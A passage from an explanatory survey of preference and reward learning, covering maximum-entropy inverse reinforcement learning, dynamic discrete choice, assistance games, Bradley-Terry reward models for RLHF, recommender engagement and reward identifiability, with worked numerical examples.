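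P(route | w) = exp(w · f) / Σ exp(w · f′)

Here f lists the route's feature counts, and the sum runs over every possible route. Finding the distribution amounts to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood, which tells the algorithm how to change the weights, is simple:

gradient = observed feature counts − feature counts expected under the current weights

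The weight on café meals goes up if the person eats at the café more often than the model predicts, and the weight on walking goes down if they walk less than predicted. When each action always has the same outcome, the likelihood has a single peak, so repeatedly making small changes to the weights that raise the likelihood will reach it.

For the diner's map, both weights start at 0, so each route has probability 1/3. The expected number of café meals is then 0.667, and the expected distance is (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.333 blocks. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.667 = 0.133 for meals and 2.2 − 2.333 = −0.133 for blocks. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.133 for meals and −0.133 for blocks.

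The routes are now worth −0.133 (doughnuts), −0.133 (main road) and −0.4 (park), which gives them probabilities of 36%, 36% and 28%. The expected walk has fallen to 2.192 blocks, which nearly matches the demonstrations. But the expected number of café meals has also fallen, to 0.638, because the penalty on walking counts against the café too. The next gradient is therefore 0.162 for meals and only 0.008 for blocks.

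| | w_meal | w_walk | Expected café meals | Expected blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 2.333 |
| After one step | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0.638 | 2.192 |
| After two steps | 0.295 | −0.126 | 0.678 | 2.271 |
| After many steps | 1.648 | −0.549 | 0.800 | 2.200 |

The final weights reproduce the 60, 20 and 20 evenings exactly. This diner values a café meal at 1.648/0.549 = 3 blocks of walking. The ratio doesn't depend on β, though the size of each weight does.

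The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm can't list them all on a real map. It works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the person would pass through each state. Adding up the features of the states, weighted by how often each is visited, gives the expected counts. The 2008 version is approximate when actions have uncertain outcomes. According to Rawat and Rust, it then makes people look too fond of risk, because its entropy term includes the randomness of both the world and the person's choices. Ziebart's 2010 maximum causal entropy model removes this bias.

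A model that scores whole routes makes different predictions from one that scores each turn, such as Bayesian IRL. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. A model that scores turns gives those two routes a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, and these probabilities change when the routes are travelled in reverse. Their own model scores whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. They regard the uneven split as a defect, but it isn't always a defect, because people may well treat two nearly identical routes as one option.

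### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving, which the researchers divided into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments. A route's 22 features were the miles driven on each kind of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

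| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn by turn, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Turn by turn, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model searches for weights under which the driver's route scores clearly better than every other route. In the turn-by-turn model, the driver is Boltzmann-rational at each junction. The two rows for this model give different ways of using it to predict a route.

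Maximum entropy did significantly better than every alternative, but the margins were modest. A model that used only the speed of each road predicted 72% of the distance, so learning the drivers' preferences added about six percentage points. The improvement over the turn-by-turn model was about one point. Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they say that nearly 80% of paths were predicted correctly. The 78.8% is a share of distance, and only 53% of trips matched closely. The test measures only prediction, so it can't show whether the drivers would agree with the learned trade-offs.

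### The economists' version

Economists had been estimating nearly the same model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust, co-author of the survey with Rawat, studied how a bus company's maintenance manager decided when to replace engines. The manager could keep an old engine, whose running costs rise with mileage, or pay for a replacement. Rust inferred both costs from records of mileage and replacements. The Python package *econirl* includes his data. Its example code estimates a replacement cost of 3.07 and an operating cost of 0.001, then computes what the manager would do if the replacement cost were 4.

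Rust's model applies the economists' random term to sequences of decisions. Each action has a reward r(s,a) plus a shock ε(a) that only the person sees. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are identical to those of maximum causal entropy. Rawat and Rust (August 2026) show that the entropy bonus equals the average value of the shocks attached to the chosen actions. The shocks also give a more natural reason to value the side street, where there is still a choice to make, because the diner may feel like something else by the time they get there.

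The calculations are also similar. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm adjusts the weights in an outer loop and solves for the person's values in an inner one, as does maximum-entropy IRL. The inner loop is slow, so in 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed estimating people's choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to compute the values. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst then needs to do the slow part only once. This is somewhat less precise, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the weights. O'Briant's 2024 dissertation, *Essays in Econometrics and Machine Learning*, compared Rust's algorithm with the projection version of feature matching in simulations. Projection was slightly less accurate but needed much less computation.

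Economists are better at predicting how people will respond to a new policy and at saying how certain the estimates are. They state which assumptions determine the reward, such as giving one action a known value, and they sometimes check predictions against experiments. In a 2006 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model only to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. IRL researchers are better at learning without a model of how the world responds and at problems with huge numbers of states, such as driving or robot control. The Google Maps reward function, for example, has 360 million parameters.

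Recent methods combine these strengths. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, give one gradient-based method for both fields that doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops valid statistical inference for rewards estimated with flexible machine-learning models. Both fields still usually assume that people know the true probabilities of their actions' outcomes. According to Rawat and Rust, learning from recorded transitions without a model of the world still makes this assumption, but implicitly.

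### Neural and adversarial versions

The original form of maximum-entropy IRL requires a list of all the states and known transition probabilities, and it must solve the whole decision problem again after every change to the reward weights. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel relaxed these requirements with guided cost learning. A neural network computes the reward from raw measurements, so nobody has to choose the features. The algorithm samples paths from a policy, which it improves only a little between changes to the reward, and reweights the samples to correct for the policy's imperfections.

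Adversarial methods use a classifier instead of feature counts to compare the machine's behaviour with the person's. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, the classifier learns to tell the person's actions from the machine's, while the machine learns to act so that the classifier can't tell them apart. This works well for imitation, but the classifier's score is a poor reward function in a new environment, because the score depends on which states people visited, and those states depended on the old environment as well as on what people wanted.

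Adversarial IRL (2018), the method behind the four-legged robot that learned to crawl, splits the score into two parts:

score = g(s,a) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The h terms account for the value of the state an action leads to, and the analyst keeps g as the reward. Justin Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant, but only if each action has a predictable outcome and the reward depends on the state alone. Economic choices rarely meet these conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Peter Lee and colleagues instead assumed that leaving the story is worth 0. This assumption let Lee's team include the text of each chapter in the state. Their model implies that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

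### Using language to pick out the features

A network that can use every measurement may learn the wrong lesson from a few demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm along a curve around a laptop. The robot may conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay near the person or move in curves. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use what the person says to narrow this down. Their method works as follows:

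1. If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a clearer version, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the instruction. This list is the mask.
3. The reward network trains on the maximum-entropy objective plus a penalty. The training procedure randomly changes each number that the mask marks as irrelevant, and the penalty grows if the reward changes as a result.

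The penalty discourages the network from using the irrelevant numbers but doesn't delete them, so the network can still recover when the mask is wrong. In simulation, a robot arm carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the researchers measured how often the learned reward agreed with the true one about which of two paths was better. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the penalty method. Deleting the numbers worked poorly when the masks came from a language model.

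When instructions were vague, the proposed clarifications included the right one 76% of the time. The resulting masks left out about 12% of the relevant numbers, compared with none when the instruction was clear. On a real robot, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. For the paths that scored best under the learned reward, the gap from the ideal was 45% smaller than with the instruction-only method, or 59% smaller when the researchers supplied correct masks.

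These gains are useful, but the preferences in the experiments combined only five features, all chosen by the researchers, and the tests of vague instructions involved one feature at a time. The method also depends on the language model's assumptions about what people usually mean. If the model wrongly marks something the person cares about as irrelevant, the penalty pushes the reward function to ignore it.

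### When the person knows the machine is learning

All the methods so far assume that the person just does the task, but a person who knows that a machine is watching might do something more helpful. For example, making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee, because it doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_person, a_robot; θ), but only the person knows θ, which describes what the person wants. The robot therefore tries to get coffee for the person rather than learning to want coffee for itself.

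In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

A person with θ = 0.51 very slightly prefers paperclips. If they act as if alone, they make two paperclips, worth 1.02, and the robot concludes that they prefer paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but a robot that expects to be taught will infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.9 to 51. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A standard IRL algorithm would wrongly infer from this choice that the person is exactly indifferent.

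Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person teaching a robot should not, in general, act as an expert would when working alone. In a navigation example, an expert walked straight to the place with the highest reward, so the robot learned little beyond where that place was. An instructive demonstration visited several good places and taught the robot more about the rewards across the map. But the best joint solution assumes that the person and the robot have agreed in advance on how to interpret each other's actions, and real users may not teach in the way the robot expects.

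The robot also gains by remaining uncertain. Before the person has done anything, a robot that considers every θ equally likely expects a reward of 45 from making 90 of one item and 50 from making 50 of each, so it makes 50 of each. As long as a mistake about θ would significantly reduce the reward, the robot also has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ to act well, not the whole history.

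Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games are hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the reward parameters θ. They also dropped the assumption that the person is rational. Still, studies up to 2024 mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer.

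*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackles a much larger problem, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

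| Simulated person with | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| no assistant | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The Minecraft assistant could start by digging the foundations, which requires little knowledge of the player's plan. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. In a study with real players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way, instead of on people's ratings of single answers, which give a model little reason to ask what the user meant. That would be considerably harder than in Minecraft, where the player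 has a complete plan to follow and every block is plainly right or wrong.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and must learn to understand each other without a shared language. It gives efficient algorithms that, over time, achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of policies would have achieved. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

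## Learning from comparisons, clicks and other everyday choices

Good demonstrations are often hard to get, but many people who can't do a task well can still tell which of two attempts is better. Some tasks have no correct answer to demonstrate. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Neither is right or wrong, but a reader can pick a favourite, and an observer can infer preferences from many such picks.

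### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published what is now the standard model of such comparisons. Each option has a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how often one option beats the other:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(β · u_a) gives the Bradley-Terry formula, with r = β · u. If we treat the diner's 100 evenings as 100 comparisons, the café's r is higher by 1.39, as before, and β is still unknown.

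The analyst fits the scores by minimising a loss. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P(the option the rater chose). Suppose the current scores are 1.0 for answer A and 0.5 for answer B, so the model gives A a 62% chance of being chosen. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97.

Each update moves the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected option. If the rater picks A and the step size is 1, A's score rises by 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 and B's falls by the same amount. The new scores are 1.38 and 0.12, which give A a 78% chance and reduce the loss to 0.25. If the rater had picked B, each score would have moved by 0.62 in the other direction. For the diner, these movements balance out over many comparisons when the model gives the café an 80% chance. The average loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing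 50% every time.

### Reward models for language models

Developers use the same loss to train language models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score. As Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe it in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a popular design takes a pretrained language model, which turns the prompt and answer into a list of features, and adds a small "score head" that turns the features into one number.
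4. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss over all the comparisons.
5. The developers then train the original language model to write answers that score highly.

Because the reward model works from features, it can score answers that no rater has seen. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so if a poem scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 2, we can't conclude that raters would prefer the poem.

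### What the model assumes

Bradley-Terry puts every option on one scale and keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the odds must still multiply. Under this model, someone who picks the café over doughnuts 4 times to 1, and doughnuts over pizza 4 times to 1, must pick the café over pizza 16 times to 1. An analyst can test this by collecting comparisons between the café and pizza. A careful rater may break the rule, for example by judging one pair of answers on accuracy and the next on tone. Lambert says that modelling preferences at best compresses several dimensions into one number. He adds that raters' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, although the loss treats each label as independent.

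The analyst must also know what the raters are judging. Raters may pick the answer that sounds more confident when the analyst wants to know which is more accurate. They may also answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted.

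### Pooling people who disagree

Developers usually fit one set of scores to comparisons from many raters. Suppose 100 raters compare three suggestions for dinner. Sixty rank a café first, then a noodle bar, then doughnuts. The other forty rank the noodle bar first, then doughnuts, then the café. Each rater compares every pair once and always picks the option they rank higher.

| | Wins against café | Wins against noodle bar | Wins against doughnuts | Total wins | Fitted score |
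|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle bar | 40 | – | 100 | 140 | 0.31 |
| Café | – | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| Doughnuts | 40 | 0 | – | 40 | −1.24 |

The fitted model ranks the noodle bar first, the café second and doughnuts third, an order that none of the 100 raters holds. It also predicts that raters will choose the noodle bar over the café 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total number of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. Dong and colleagues credit this result to a 2024 paper by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues. The noodle bar comes first because everyone prefers it to doughnuts. If the developer had left doughnuts out, the café would have come first. Adding or removing one of the answers shown to raters can therefore change how the others rank, even though each rater's own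 ranking is fixed and consistent.

Adding more raters of the same kinds wouldn't help. Fitting each group separately would help, but the developer would need to know which group each rater belongs to. If one suggestion has to serve everybody, someone must decide how to weigh the two groups, and fitting a single score amounts to choosing the Borda count.

### Why better features don't remove disagreement

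Pooled comparisons can also form a cycle. In an example from Dong and colleagues, answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern. No set of scores can reproduce it, because the score differences around the cycle must add up to 0, but each of the three comparisons requires a difference of ln 2, for a total of 2.08. The best-fitting scores rate all three answers equally and so predict 50% for every comparison.

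A reward model may not even notice the cycle, since it can only distinguish answers whose features differ. Dong and colleagues ask what happens as the features become more detailed. They compare the reward model with an ideal model that knows the true pooled percentages, and prove that the difference in loss has exactly two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss is the information lost when different answers get the same features. The agreement cost comes from comparisons that the features distinguish but no single score can fit. Adding detail to the features reduces the embedding loss but can reveal more cycles, which tends to raise the agreement cost. In the example, the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison whether A and C have the same features or all three answers have different ones, but it is all embedding loss in the first case and all agreement cost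 in the second.

Dong and colleagues found that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, both in simulated data and in people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers. They conclude that the richest features may not be the best. However, a model with more detailed features can always give the same scores as one without the extra detail, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit its total loss can't be higher. When the total does rise, the cause must be something other than the extra detail itself, such as imperfect fitting or a limit on the scores the model may give. The proof does show that a larger network won't necessarily remove the remaining error, because some of it may be real disagreement between people.

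### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

In robotics and games, raters usually compare two short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that they judge each clip by its partial return, the total reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, which is how much value the actions in the clip gave up compared with the best available ones:

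regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)]

The sum runs over the steps in the clip, and V\*(s) is the value of the best action in state s. Consider two clips that start at the crossroads and stop after one step, with the values from the earlier table:

| Clip | Reward during clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| turns left and reaches the doughnut shop | 8 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| turns right and reaches the side street | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

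If raters compare partial return, more than 99.9% will choose the left turn, because the clip ends before the café meal. If they compare regret, 73% will choose the right turn. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return.

To test the two models, they taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, with the rewards stated in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost. After screening, they had 1,812 choices between clips, made by 50 people. Regret predicted the choices held back from fitting better than partial return did, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing, which means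 the models typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% and 54%.

The difference mattered more for learning a reward function. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model more often led to near-optimal driving, and with large sets both models did. The partial-return model also needed extra comparisons, which the researchers had collected especially to help it. Without them, it led to worse driving than moving at random. One reason is that adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher partial return. But it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so that the van does best by never reaching its destination.

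The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they lack expertise. The regret and partial return models also differ in how they treat luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

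A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. At the crossroads, the algorithm would learn a reward of −1 for turning left and 0 for turning right. These rewards favour the better turn on this map, but they wouldn't transfer to another map because they are attached to the turns rather than the meals. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the distinction mostly disappears in current language model training, which usually treats a whole answer as a single decision. It could matter again when raters compare long conversations or tasks with many steps.

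### Teaching raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how the raters choose, instead of improving the model of the raters. They tested three kinds of intervention in a similar delivery game. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched an error-free version of the target rule.

| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
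| Show the relevant number beside each clip | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then test in a different game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the number requires the true reward function, so it works only in a laboratory. Rewording the question and teaching people about regret don't require it. In the rewording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return, while asking about decision-making made little difference. Teaching regret in one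 game also failed to carry over to another. The researchers suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game.

Most of the interventions also more often produced reward functions that led to near-optimal driving. The clearest exception was teaching partial return and testing in the same game, which made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to the problem with adding a constant to every step.

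The evidence is limited. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests treat each choice as a separate observation, even though each person made about 50. Screening for comprehension and attention removed 19 of 49 people from the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, so the results describe people who understood the game unusually well.

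The interventions can improve measurement or change what is measured, depending on which rule people are taught. "Which path has the highest score so far?" is clearer than "Which do you prefer?", and asking it improves measurement if the analyst interprets the answers as scores so far. But people didn't always think the path with the higher score was better. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those taught partial return rated their rule 4.2 on average, and those taught regret rated theirs 6.3. The control groups' choices also matched regret more often than partial return. Training people to follow partial return therefore replaces their own judgement of the clips with a calculation, while training them to follow regret stays closer to what they already do.

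Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't fully test this, because the participants had learned the reward function, a list of dollar values, from the researchers. A rater comparing poems has no such list, and lessons in how to compare poems might well change the rater's taste. One way to reduce this risk is to ask about both partial return and regret and keep the answers separate. The researchers point out that the answers can complement each other, since partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

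### Clicks and considered wishes

Recommender systems learn mostly from choices that people make without being asked, such as clicks, shares and time spent watching. An analyst can treat a click as a comparison in which the person chose one item over the others on the screen. These data are plentiful and easy to collect, but they favour whatever people choose on impulse. A food app used by the weak-willed diner would learn to show doughnuts just as the diner reached the crossroads.

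Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan study this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one forward-looking. The platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can measure only their engagement. Whether more engagement makes users happier depends on what the platform changed to get it.

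Suppose someone spends 10 minutes a day on a feed, and each minute is worth 1 more to them than whatever else they would have done. The platform tries two changes. Each minute the person stays only on impulse is worth 1 less than the alternative.

| Version of the feed | Worthwhile minutes | Impulsive minutes | Time on feed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More good articles | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
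| Harder to stop scrolling | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Both changes double the time spent on the feed, so the platform can't distinguish them by that figure alone. If the third version kept the person scrolling for 30 minutes, the net benefit would be −10, and someone who expected this would delete the app. A platform that increases engagement step by step may therefore lose the user without warning.

The timing of choices sometimes helps to separate the two sets of preferences. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Katherine Milkman and colleagues found that customers of an online DVD rental service kept documentaries longer than action films. When people order films for later, they seem to choose more of the films they think they ought to watch than they want when the night comes.

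Another approach is to ask people, as Smitha Milli and colleagues did in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for each user with the posts the same user would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected.

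The audit shows that engagement can be a poor guide to what people say they want, but stated preferences can also mislead, because people may give the answer that sounds respectable or misjudge what they will enjoy. When Milli's team re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the posts showed less anger and hostility, but there were signs that users would see more posts they already agreed with. A platform that uses both engagement and stated preferences still has to decide which to follow when they conflict.

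### What an intact vase shows

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it.

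The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances Alice has had to break the vase. Suppose someone who doesn't care about it would knock it over on half of trips across the room, and someone who does care would do so on 5%. If the robot starts by thinking both equally likely, one safe trip raises the probability that Alice cares to 66%, and ten safe trips raise it to 99.8%. If the vase is in a corner that nobody walks through, it will survive whether or not Alice cares about it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact.

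The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, is a version of maximum causal entropy IRL that needs only one observed state:

1. Start with a guess at the weights in Alice's reward function.
2. Consider every sequence of past actions that could have led to the present state, and work out how probable each one is under those weights.
3. For each sequence, calculate the change in the weights that would make it more likely, as if it were a demonstration.
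4. Average these changes according to the probabilities, update the weights and repeat.

The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward function and its explicit instructions.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase and also a toy train that moved around a track. A robot using a simpler method, which penalised every change to the room, immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In another world, the robot had no instructions but saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and it correctly inferred that it should pick more. It failed in the world where the vase was far from Alice's route. But when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase.

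The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what not to do, because the vase appears to have survived even more trips. But it learns less about what to do, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples very much.

These tests relied on hand-chosen features and a complete model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with trained neural networks. Its algorithm reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state, although that state came from a robot already performing the skill optimally. A real room is harder to interpret, because several people with different aims may have shaped it. People also value some things that don't result from their actions. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in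 the atmosphere, which their method would not recognise as something people want.

Even in a simple world, one state may have several explanations. In the last of the five tests, the toy train needed batteries. The robot saw the train running and one of the two batteries gone, and inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The two preferences were nearly indistinguishable because either would have led her to put the battery in the train.

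## What actions leave open even when the model of the person is right

Alice's robot had seen only one state of one room. More observation would settle some questions about what she wants, but not all of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even unlimited demonstrations or comparisons between paths equally well, a problem called partial identifiability. To isolate this problem, suppose the observer has the right behavioural model, knows β, γ and the transition probabilities, and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state.

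Counting shows why a gap remains. The crossroads map has two states with two actions each, so there are four rewards to find. But the probabilities of the two actions in a state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only one number per state, or two in all. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same argument for any number of states and actions, and find that one number per state always stays free. For a maximum-entropy person, they give a formula for every reward function that fits:

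r(s,a) = α · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(s′)

For each state s, the observer can choose any number for v(s), the person's value for being in that state, and the resulting reward function will reproduce the policy π exactly. Behaviour therefore shows which action is better in a situation, but doesn't directly show how good the situation is.

### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, which would not alter an optimal person's behaviour. But a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person would make fewer mistakes if the number were above 1, so an observer who knows β would notice the change.

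The second change, potential shaping, moves reward from one step to another. The analyst gives each state an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for each step:

new r(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains γ · Φ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Discounting multiplies the later loss by γ, so the gain and loss cancel on every route.

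For example, give the side street a potential of 10, and give the crossroads and the end of the evening 0. With γ at 0.9, the rewards and values become:

| State | Action | Old reward | New reward | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | left, to the doughnuts | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Crossroads | right, to the side street | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Side street | go on to the café | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
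| Side street | turn back | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Under the new rewards, the diner enjoys turning into the side street, gets nothing from the café meal and hates turning back. But turning right is still worth 1 more than turning left, and going on is still worth 1.9 more than turning back. A Boltzmann-rational diner therefore behaves exactly as before.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the process never ends, but not if it can end, as it can in the delivery game.

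The third change, redistribution, concerns actions with uncertain results. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

Σ p(s′|s,a) · new r(s,a,s′) = Σ p(s′|s,a) · r(s,a,s′)

Results that never occur have a probability of 0, so their rewards can be anything at all.

An optimal person leaves still more open, because the observer sees only which action is best. If doughnuts are worth 8, a diner who always turns right would do so for any café meal worth more than about 8.9. A diner who makes mistakes gives more away, since the frequency of the mistakes shows how much better the right turn is. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which changes each standard model conceals:

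| Change to the reward function | Optimality | Boltzmann rationality, β known | Maximum causal entropy, α known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | hidden | visible | visible |
| Potential shaping | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Redistribution | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Other changes that keep the same best actions | hidden | visible | visible |

These results assume a finite number of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of maximum-entropy behaviour to continuous states and actions, such as the position of a robot arm. When the transition probabilities are fixed, the only changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same are again shaping and changes to the reward for events of probability zero.

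### Using the reward function somewhere new

Suppose a restaurant offers a surprise dish, which is x or y with equal chance, and that the diner can instead have a sandwich worth 0.5. Compare two reward functions:

| | Dish x | Dish y | Surprise dish, equal chance | Surprise dish, always y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second reward function | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

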